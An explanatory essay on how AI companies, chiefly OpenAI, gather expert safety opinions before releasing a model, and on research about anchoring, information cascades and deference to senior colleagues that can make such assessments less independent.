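# Independent safety assessments before an AI release, and how to stop experts deferring to a senior colleague

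## Who gives safety opinions before an AI release, and who decides

Before an AI company offers a new model to the public, it asks people who understand the dangers whether the model is safe enough. Some are its own researchers and security engineers, and others come from universities or testing organisations. They are needed to interpret test results, for example to judge whether a test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous skill, or whether a filter that stopped the company's testers for a week would also stop a criminal who kept trying for a year. OpenAI relied on such opinions as well as test scores when it concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "expert assessments" beside the results of its internal tests.

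An invented case shows how a company can ask many experts and learn little. Three days before the launch of a model that is good at biology, eight people meet to advise the chief executive. The chief scientist opens the meeting by saying that she has reviewed the results and is comfortable with them. The eight then speak in turn, and all of them approve. The chief executive reads in the minutes that the decision was unanimous. Yet the evening before, a biologist in the group had thought that the main test covered too little real laboratory work to show that the model was harmless. She kept quiet because she assumed that the chief scientist knew something she did not. A security engineer had doubted that the filter against harmful requests would hold for a month, but he did not want to be the one who delayed the launch.

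The minutes would look the same if all eight had checked the evidence and found nothing wrong, so the chief executive cannot tell how many of the eight approvals simply repeat the opening speech. The chief scientist may be right, and the biologist may have been sensible to trust her, but the chief executive wanted the biologist's own opinion and did not get it.

The *release decision* is the choice to release a model, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. The *decision-maker* is the person or body with authority over that choice, in this case the chief executive. An *assessor* is anyone, inside or outside the company, whom the company asks for a safety judgment to inform the release decision. A *senior voice* is a person whose rank or reputation gives others a reason to adopt their view, or at least not to contradict it. The chief scientist is a senior voice although she has no authority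 over the release, and a famous professor on a short consulting contract could be one too. *Deference* means giving another person's view in place of one's own. It can come from trust in the other person's knowledge, as with the biologist, or from fear of the consequences of disagreeing, as with the engineer.

### Three meanings of "independent"

A company that calls its safety review independent may mean that the assessors formed their opinions separately, that they are outside the chain of command, or that they worked from different evidence. People often confuse these kinds of independence, but a company can have any one of them without the others.

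A *separate judgment* is one that an assessor records before learning what the other assessors or the decision-maker think. The company in the invented case could have collected eight of these by asking everyone for a written page the evening before, with no outsiders and hardly any money. The biologist would probably have written down their doubt. The engineer might not have, since he would still have known which answer the company hoped for and who would read the page.

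An *outside evaluator*, an assessor whom the company does not employ and who does not report to it, avoids the engineer's problem because she has no promotion to lose there, though she may have a contract to lose. But she can still defer to the company's senior staff. Suppose the company invites a university virologist to a meeting where the chief scientist speaks first, and the virologist, who knows far more about viruses than about language models, simply agrees. The company can now advertise that it consulted an external expert, but the chief executive has only heard the chief scientist's opinion repeated.

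Evidence is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose all eight assessors work for other organisations and write their opinions in separate rooms, but each reads the same forty-page test report, and the report contains a mistake. All eight may then reach the same wrong conclusion, and comparing their opinions would not reveal it, because none of them had access to other evidence. An assessor who had run a different test or read the model's raw answers might have caught the mistake.

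In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models from within its own labs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. That access lets the evaluators produce their own evidence, but it also gives them many chances to hear the company's interpretation of the evidence before they have formed their own.

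### The route through OpenAI

OpenAI has published enough of its rules for an outsider to trace a safety opinion from the test results to the board. The main document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), governs models that might contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). This version dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework the company was applying.

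Suppose the biologist from the invented case works at OpenAI and has the same doubt about the same test. Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. Her doubt could go in the report as an observation about the test.

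The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it has not. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which might be a laboratory study, an attack by human experts on the model's defences or an assessment by a third party. The group does not have to follow the scores, because OpenAI wants the finding to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The biologist's opinion would count most at this stage, because a test that leaves out the hard parts of laboratory work produces a reassuring score, and only somebody who knows laboratory work is likely to notice the omission.

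If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, how much risk remains and any notable limitations of the information. The group may ask independent experts for their opinions on this evidence, but it does not have to. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI says the group will strive to make its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable aim, but it also gives an engineer who dislikes delaying a launch one more reason to drop a doubt.

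OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the text, says the advisory group's "guidance" goes to OpenAI Leadership for the final decision. Leadership here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to release and whether to accept the remaining risk. They can do so without the advisory group taking part, and OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

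The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board of directors can reverse the decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process, review decisions and require reports from leadership.

The outline is older than the 2025 text. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes a first version in which a group advises, leadership decides and the board can veto. Under that version, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower on a four-level risk scale once their safeguards were in place. OpenAI has since dropped the lower levels of the scale. It may now release a model with a "High" capability if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the advisory group assesses. The quality of the group's judgment therefore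 matters more under the current rules, because no score can determine whether the safeguards are sufficient.

That judgment is hardly independent of the chain of command. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so anyone who wants another term depends on the person they are advising. The members also work largely from the same two reports, so a mistake in the testing reaches all of them unless they ask for a deep dive or an outside opinion. The board's committee is more independent, because the chief executive cannot overrule the board. But under the framework, the committee gets its reports and information from leadership, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

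The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group. This would shift real authority to the group, but it wouldn't change how members form their views, and it could make any weakness in that process more serious. Leadership appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If the group had the last word and its members deferred to the chair, one person chosen by leadership would decide whether the release went ahead.

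In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the new document refers back to it for the details of who decides on a release. The new document adds a useful requirement that OpenAI document why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would stop holding. It also gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from external experts but doesn't have to, and their recommendations inform the written justification "as available and appropriate".

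The latest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders, and it requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Early review is sensible because an unreleased model can also do damage, but it makes later dissent harder. By the time a public release is considered, colleagues have been using the model in their daily work and the company has already judged it safe enough for internal use. An assessor who objects then contradicts that earlier approval as well as the people in the room.

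OpenAI also writes in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. This wording is looser than the April 2025 framework, under which the group reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. The two are compatible if the post also covers the smaller judgments that staff make along the way. It is unclear from this sentence alone which determinations must go to the group.

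### Who held the posts in 2026

In July Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and the company moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relies on reporting by Wired, quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. An earlier role may well improve the models, but the reorganization also puts the people who assess them under an executive who is responsible for research as well as safety.

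OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) first repeated that account and then added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson also denied it and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams now do the work, divided by subject.

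TNW fairly summarizes the case for the division. A company can file warnings with a central risk team and forget them, and a specialist who sits with the engineers sees problems sooner. But no single team now sees all the risks, and OpenAI had not said which senior people would decide on a critical threshold. Working closely with engineers can both help and hinder independent judgment. A biosecurity lead who works among the people building a model knows it well, but also knows how much they want to ship it. The new arrangement could still produce a useful, separate judgment on each of the three subjects if somebody collected them before the leads talked to each other or heard from Jain.

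Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), announced on 9 September that he was joining the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. His presence seems to make the committee less likely to approve leadership's proposals without scrutiny. But he is also a senior figure, and colleagues who know less about alignment have good reason to wait to hear what he thinks.

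### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers have similar policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists accountability among the shared features, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out their policies. METR also stresses that each policy is distinct, so OpenAI's sequence of advisory group, chief executive and board does not show how Anthropic decides under its Responsible Scaling Policy, or Google DeepMind under its Frontier Safety Framework.

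The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and notes its commitments to third-party audits, but asks the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the policy. A commitment to pause under stated conditions limits the decision-maker's discretion in advance, so a persuasive colleague is less able to change the decision once those conditions hold. When a company loosens such a commitment, the decision depends more on the judgment of the people in the meeting, and so on how the company collects their opinions.

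### Where OpenAI's rules are silent

Neither the April 2025 framework nor the May 2026 one requires assessors to record their judgments before they confer, sets an order of speaking, or requires anyone to tell the decision-maker that an assessor disagreed. OpenAI may do all of this without publishing it, so outsiders cannot know. If the chair opened a meeting by announcing a conclusion, a new member of the advisory group could not point to a rule against it in either framework.

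If the biologist does speak up, the group may still recommend release. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI has the group send leadership its recommendation, any applicable risks and its rationale, and the company documents the group's decision and reasoning. Her point might be passed on as a limitation of the test, for example that it covers only part of laboratory work. That is useful, but the chief executive would learn how much an expert thinks the gap matters only by also hearing that the group's only biologist would not release the model. The rules do not require anyone to pass that on.

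The biologist has other channels. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can also raise a concern about a violation of the framework or about how the company is carrying it out. Raising a concern suits someone who has seen a colleague skip a required test. It is less suited to the more ordinary case in which everyone followed the procedure and she reads the evidence differently.

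Whether staff use such channels depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the advisory group, among others. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. The published facts do not show who is right. Colleagues will still draw their own conclusions, and an assessor who fears the consequences of disagreeing will act on that fear even if it is unfounded.

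OpenAI has an explicit rule for disagreements about publishing incidents of unintended model behaviour. In September 2026 it set out how researchers should report these incidents. The reports go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains. Any employee may propose an incident for publication, and if opinions differ on whether to publish it, the question goes to the advisory group for a decision, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When the advisory group disagrees about a model release, however, the April 2025 framework lets the group's chair settle its position, and the chair has no written duty to tell the chief executive that the group was split.

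## How an early or senior opinion changes the others

In the invented meeting, everyone approved the release after the chief scientist said she was comfortable with it. Her colleagues may have agreed because hearing her opinion shifted their own estimates, because they trusted her, because each followed the people who had already spoken, or because they were afraid to object. A company needs to tell these causes apart because a remedy for one may not fix another.

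### Four reasons to agree

*Anchoring* is the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a number or conclusion seen earlier. Suppose the chief scientist mentions that she sees a 2% chance of somebody breaking through the filter in the first month. The security engineer has not settled on a figure. He starts from 2%, thinks of a few reasons to go higher and stops at 5%, although he might have written 20% if he hadn't heard her estimate. This can happen even if he neither admires nor fears her. A secret ballot would not help, because he believes his 5%. He needs to commit to a figure before he hears hers.

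Trust in a better-informed person works differently. The biologist sincerely came to prefer the chief scientist's view to her own, so her doubt would not return if she committed to a figure or voted in secret after the speech. Someone has to ask her both what her own evidence suggested and what she concluded after hearing the chief scientist.

A *cascade* is a run of people who each follow earlier opinions and so stop adding their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) both explain how this happens. A cascade can start without a senior colleague. Suppose equally able assessors give their opinions in turn, and each reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time and goes by their own reading when the opinions balance. The first two say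 "safe". The third reads the evidence as unsafe, but she has two readings against her one, so she also says "safe". The fourth realises that the third would have said "safe" whatever she had read, so he counts only the first two readings. Even if his own reading is "unsafe", they outnumber it, and he says "safe" too. Everyone after him does the same.

The whole line now depends on two people. They are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%. Otherwise they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. So about 16% of cascades (9 out of 58) settle on the wrong answer, however many people join them. If a hundred such people voted separately and made unrelated mistakes, the majority would almost always be right. Banerjee argues more generally that following others is rational for each person but inefficient for the group.

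Cascades are also fragile. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 model, explains that a little new public information can reverse the whole group's behaviour. For example, one bad test result might quickly turn eight approvals into eight objections. The assessors could avoid a cascade by all answering at once, or by sharing what they saw in the evidence as well as their conclusions.

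Fear for their reputation can make people agree with others even when they privately think the others are wrong. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe managers who ignore substantial private information and copy other managers' investments. If able people tend to see the same things, agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability, and a manager whose investment fails looks unlucky rather than incompetent if others made the same one. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in this model can benefit from copying even if able people don't tend to see the same things, except in degenerate cases. Reputational herding may therefore arise more easily than the original argument implied.

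A release decision gives the engineer especially strong reasons to agree with his colleagues. If he approves and the filter fails, they were all wrong too. If he objects and the company delays, nobody may ever learn whether the filter would have failed, so he can rarely prove he was right. He may also fear for his bonus or job, even if he writes his opinion before the meeting.

### What eight opinions are worth

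All four causes make people more likely to be wrong together. The *effective number of opinions* is how many unrelated judgments would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of assessors and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r is 0, one person's mistake doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. With eight assessors and r = 0.6, the result is 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5. The chief executive therefore gets about as much information from the eight assessors as from one and a half independent ones.

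The formula comes from how much averaging reduces error. Suppose n assessors estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a filter fails, and their errors have the same variance (the average squared error, if nobody is systematically too high or too low). If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average is the individual variance divided by n. If the errors have correlation r, averaging doesn't remove the part they share, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of unrelated opinions whose average would be equally accurate.

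Adding assessors helps little if r stays high. Twenty assessors with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent opinions, and adding more can never raise that above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If the company keeps the original eight and reduces r to 0.2, they are worth about 3.3. It would usually do better to find out why its assessors make the same mistakes than to add another dozen.

Correlation can come from sources other than an opening speech, such as a faulty test report that everyone reads. To estimate its own r, a company would need a history of past judgments and a reliable way of finding out which were wrong. The value of 0.6 is an illustration. The formula assumes numerical estimates of equal quality, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

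### A senior who speaks first

The harm from hearing the senior first is easiest to see in a small calculation. A panel has one senior and six juniors. The senior is right 85% of the time and each junior 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The panel members' errors are independent.

Suppose the senior speaks first and says the model is safe. The odds that she is right are 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. A junior whose own reading points to "unsafe" has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1, in the other direction. Dividing 5.7 by 2.3 gives odds of about 2.4 to 1 that the model is safe, a probability of 71%, so the junior agrees with the senior. The next junior knows that the previous one would have agreed whatever their own reading was, so she learns nothing from that agreement and makes the same calculation.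 All six juniors follow the senior, and the panel is right as often as she is, 85% of the time.

Now suppose all seven write down their judgments separately and the chief executive combines them. Under these assumptions, the best method is to weight each vote by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The senior's weight is ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 and each junior's is ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, so the senior counts for slightly more than two juniors. The panel overrules her only when at least five of the six juniors disagree with her. If four disagree and two agree, the net two votes against her weigh slightly less than her own.

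| The senior is | How often | Juniors who must be right for the panel to be right | Chance of that | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | At least 2 of 6 | 98.9% | 84.1% |
| Wrong | 15% | At least 5 of 6 | 42.0% | 6.3% |

The panel is now right 90.4% of the time, and its errors fall from 15 in every hundred decisions to fewer than 10, with the same people and the same evidence. The chief executive doesn't need to know exactly how accurate each person is, since a simple majority of the seven votes would be right 90.2% of the time.

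Separate votes also help the chief executive judge the risk. If all seven say "safe" without having heard each other, the probability that the model is safe is 99.9%, but if they all say it after the senior has spoken, the probability is still only 85%. If the senior says "safe" while four of the six juniors say "unsafe", it is about 51%. The weighted vote would narrowly favour release, but few people would release a model with a roughly 49% chance of being dangerous. When the senior speaks first, the chief executive never finds out that the panel was this divided.

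These gains depend on the experts' errors being unrelated. Suppose that in six decisions out of ten the juniors all rely on one test, and so are all right or all wrong together. The correlation between their errors is then 0.6. When they share a test, they always outvote the senior, and the panel is right only 70% of the time. Over all ten decisions the panel is right about 78% of the time, so a chief executive who counts votes without asking where the opinions came from would do worse than one who listens to the senior alone.

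### Estate agents and judges

Experiments show that professionals can be prone to anchoring even after years of experience. In a 1987 study, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and estimate its value after seeing different listing prices. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that agents who saw a listing price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in listing price moved the agents' average valuation by $14,550.

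Researchers often divide the change in the estimates by the change in the anchor and call the result an anchoring index. Here it is 49%. A later field experiment with agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found 67% for the agents. Neither figure measures anchoring alone, because a listing price can contain real information. An owner may know that the roof leaks or that the neighbours have just sold for a high price, so a sensible agent might give the listing price some weight.

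Studies of criminal sentencing come closer to ruling out this explanation. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges sentenced the same crime after considering a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The judges knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student, yet those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, more than a third of the gap between the demands.

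*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies with experienced legal professionals. In one, the sentencing demand came from an irrelevant source. In another, the researchers told participants that the demand was random. In the last, participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. Their sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies. Neither trust nor fear explains the dice result, because dice have no legal expertise and no influence over anyone's career.

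A colleague's opening guess may therefore sway an assessor even when everyone knows it is rough. But the sentencing experiments used prepared cases, while a release assessor may spend weeks with the evidence and arrive with a firm view. A panel will also often hear several numbers, and Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased* quotes a research synthesis in which several prominent numbers seemed to limit anchoring in legal decisions. The risk is probably greatest when an assessor has not yet formed an estimate and hears only one number.

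### Reviewers who saw invented scores

A release panel is more like a panel of scientists reviewing research proposals than a single judge who has been shown a number. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports an experiment with such reviewers during a 2017 competition for early-stage medical research. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals online. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, then saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and set the whole range above or below the reviewer's own score, choosing the direction at random when the scale left room for either. The reviewer could then change the original score.

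Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own in 47.1% of reviews. In a control group, reviewers saw only their own scores again and had the same chance to revise them, but none did. Nearly all the changes were towards the invented scores, and most were by a single point. One point can still matter when only the best proposals win money. The researchers calculated that only about a third of the original winners would still have won if the revised scores had counted.

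Nobody in the experiment knew who anyone else was, so reviewers had no career reason to conform, and fear is an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are trust and anchoring, which the experiment's design cannot separate. The reviewers had reason to adjust their opinions, because they believed several qualified people had read the same proposal and all disagreed with them in the same direction. That would have been useful evidence if it had been true. An AI company that removes all fear from its process could still find that half its assessors adjust their opinions after seeing other people's.

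The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men, after the researchers allowed for factors such as academic rank and confidence. These differences are weaker evidence than the randomised result, because researchers can't randomly assign citation counts or gender. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, letting a panel revise its opinions together gives extra weight to its most eminent members, even when nobody knows who they are.

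Reviewers were most reluctant to give up low opinions of a proposal. They raised very low scores only 24% of the time, but lowered very high scores 64% of the time. If assessors behaved the same way, they would be more likely to keep a firm objection to a release than strong support for one. It would be risky to count on this, because a reviewer loses nothing by rejecting a stranger's proposal, while an assessor who objects to a launch may disappoint everyone around them.

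### Captains and first officers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. On most flights, one pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and is supposed to challenge mistakes. The captain outranks the first officer, whichever of them is flying.

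The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents (81%) covered by the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). Captains and first officers normally take turns, so captains fly about half of all flights. But captains may keep the controls in bad weather, and they usually steer on the ground. When the investigators excluded the 22 accidents in which such circumstances might explain who was flying, the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

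The NTSB said it could not determine any particular significance in the pattern, and it did not conclude that planes are safer when the junior pilot flies and the senior one feels free to criticise. Fifteen accidents are few, and another possible explanation is that some of the captains in those accidents had too much to do while flying. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the other pilot was.

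The investigators also counted 70 failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, spread over 31 of the accidents. First officers made 54 of them, but they were the monitoring pilot on more than 80% of the accident flights, so they had most of the opportunities to fail. The types of error that went unchallenged are stronger evidence of deference. Tactical decisions, such as continuing a landing approach that the crew should have abandoned, made up 22% of the original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones.

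In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the head of the US aviation regulator, the NTSB suggested why it is harder for a first officer to question a captain's decision than to point out a forgotten switch. Nobody can dispute that the switch was forgotten. To question a decision, the first officer must first conclude that the captain has judged wrongly, then choose a moment to speak, and may worry that the captain will hear an attack on his authority. When the mistake is a failure to act, there is often no obvious moment to speak, and the first officer can always wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will notice.

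Safety assessors face much the same difficulty. It is much harder to tell the chief scientist that the company should stop than to tell her that a table has the wrong date, especially when each day of waiting might bring a reassuring result. But the accident records cannot show how often junior pilots stayed silent because of rank. The investigators could not tell whether a first officer had missed an error or had seen it and said nothing. They also studied only flights that ended badly, so they had no count of the times a junior pilot spoke up and everyone landed safely.

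### Evidence that people listen too little

A large body of research points the other way. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and may then revise. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance towards another person's estimate that someone moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

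If the engineer first puts the chance of a filter failure at 20%, hears a colleague say 10% and moves to 16%, he has moved four of the ten points between them, so his weight of advice is 0.4. The weight ranges from 0 if he ignores the colleague to 1 if he adopts the colleague's number. If he and the colleague are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, he should move halfway.

People usually move less than that. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal that put the typical weight given to advice between 0.2 and 0.3, and a later meta-analysis that found an average of 0.39. That meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) by Bailey, Leon and colleagues, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. A separate literature search, in *Social information use and social information waste* (2021), found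 45 to 49 studies, depending on how ambiguous cases are treated, in which people clearly gave too little weight to information from others.

Even the medical reviewers left their scores unchanged in more than half of the reviews, although they believed that several other experts unanimously disagreed with them. Teplitskiy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts, like novices, undervalue advice. A company that worries only about deference might overlook an assessor who refuses to listen to others.

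These findings weaken the claim that people usually defer to the first opinion they hear. They are less reassuring about a meeting with the chief scientist, because the adviser in such an experiment is typically a stranger with no power over the participant's career, and there is no imminent launch. In Bailey and colleagues' analysis, the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice was information suggesting that the adviser was good, and a chief scientist's title suggests this.

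Giving modest weight to a senior colleague's estimate can also make a group's judgment worse while improving each person's. Suppose seven assessors and one senior colleague are equally accurate and have unrelated errors. Each of the seven hears the senior's estimate and moves 39% of the way towards it, as in the meta-analysis. The average squared error of their individual estimates falls by nearly half. But the average of the seven estimates becomes less accurate, only about as good as the average of five estimates from people who heard nothing. This is because the assessors' separate mistakes partly cancel out when averaged, but each estimate now also contains 39% of the senior's mistake, which averaging cannot remove. Assessors can therefore give advice too little weight to make their own estimates as accurate as possible, yet too much weight for a chief executive who relies on the group's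 average.

A large trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning tested more directly whether the first speaker sways a discussion. Reviewers submitted written reviews and then discussed the papers. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, randomly divided a set of papers into two groups. They asked the most positive reviewer of each paper to open the discussion in one group, and the most negative in the other. The trial involved about 1,500 papers and 2,000 reviewers, according to AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020). If the first speaker had swayed the others, the conference should have accepted more of the papers in the group with positive openers, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

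This trial is good evidence that speaking first doesn't always give someone control of a discussion. It is weaker evidence about meetings where people arrive without having written anything, because these reviewers had already committed themselves to an opinion. The person who spoke first did so because of a score and had no authority over the others. We can't tell from the trial whether the written reviews protected the reviewers from the first speaker's influence or whether the speaking order would have made no difference anyway.

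### When deferring to the senior is right

Sometimes the senior colleague does know better, and a junior who gives both views equal weight makes the answer worse. *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is correct only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own first estimate. A chief scientist who has read a confidential report on a criminal group's methods deserves more weight on that subject than a colleague who hasn't. The security engineer should defer to the biologist about viruses, and she should defer to him about filters. The chief executive should then count their agreement on each subject as one opinion, not two.

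In the calculated example, deferring to the senior would not make the panel less accurate if the six juniors were right only 55% of the time and she was still right 85% of the time. Even if all six independently disagreed with her, she would still be more likely to be right, so the panel would be right 85% of the time whether or not it heard the juniors. If the juniors were right 70% of the time, she would have to be right more than 99.4% of the time for her opinion to outweigh all six of theirs.

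A junior in that panel who defers is still behaving sensibly, because she is right 85% of the time when she follows the senior, compared with 70% if she kept to her own reading. But the chief executive asked seven people so that he could weigh what they knew himself, and he can't do that if they have already adjusted their answers to match the senior's. She can be honest and useful by reporting both views: on her own reading, the laboratory test was too weak to support a release, and after hearing the chief scientist, she would approve it.

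In practice, nobody knows that a senior assessor is right 85% of the time. Companies make few major release decisions, and a model that causes no visible harm in its first year may still have been unsafe. So colleagues judge the senior assessor by her rank, reputation and confidence. These may be good evidence of her knowledge of language models but poor evidence that she can judge whether a determined amateur could follow a laboratory protocol. Bailey and colleagues warn that people can lose the benefit of combining opinions when they give too much weight to inaccurate advice they think is good. The biologist who kept quiet could have asked the chief scientist what she knew.

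## Choosing assessors who do not depend on the decision-maker

A company can make its assessors less likely to make the same mistake by choosing people who work for different employers, use different methods, see different evidence and have different stakes in the launch.

In the invented case, the chief executive could keep the biologist and the security engineer but give some of the other six seats to new people. A university virologist would have no reason to care about the launch date. A professional hacker would attack the filter instead of reading a description of it. An employee whose bonus depends on another product would know the company's systems without needing this launch to go ahead. Each might still be wrong, but they would be less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

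### One test and many readers

Suppose the company's biology test wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models. Eight outside experts read the results in separate rooms, and none of them misreads anything. If the model is dangerous, there is a 10% chance that the test clears it and all eight approve. Hiring eighty more experts would not lower that chance, because they would all be reading the same results.

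Now suppose the company gives four of the eight assessors the results of a different test, which is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes. A dangerous model passes both tests only 1% of the time. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, it is 90% likely to be safe after eight approvals based on one test, and 99% likely after eight approvals based on both. But if the company investigates whenever a model fails either test, it will investigate almost 10% of safe models instead of 5%.

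These gains shrink if both tests tend to miss the same thing. Two written exams about viruses may both fail to measure whether a model can guide someone through lab work. A company that already has one exam would probably learn more from watching beginners attempt the work with the model's help than from a second one.

OpenAI uses outsiders in ways that produce different amounts of new evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations, in which outside teams run their own tests, as well as reviews of the company's methods and trials by subject experts.

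OpenAI chose a review of methods for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers tried to retrain the model to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it, an experiment that few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat. The reviewers studied the method and records of the model's test runs, then recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. A reviewer in this position can find a badly designed step but can't find out what a different experiment would have shown.

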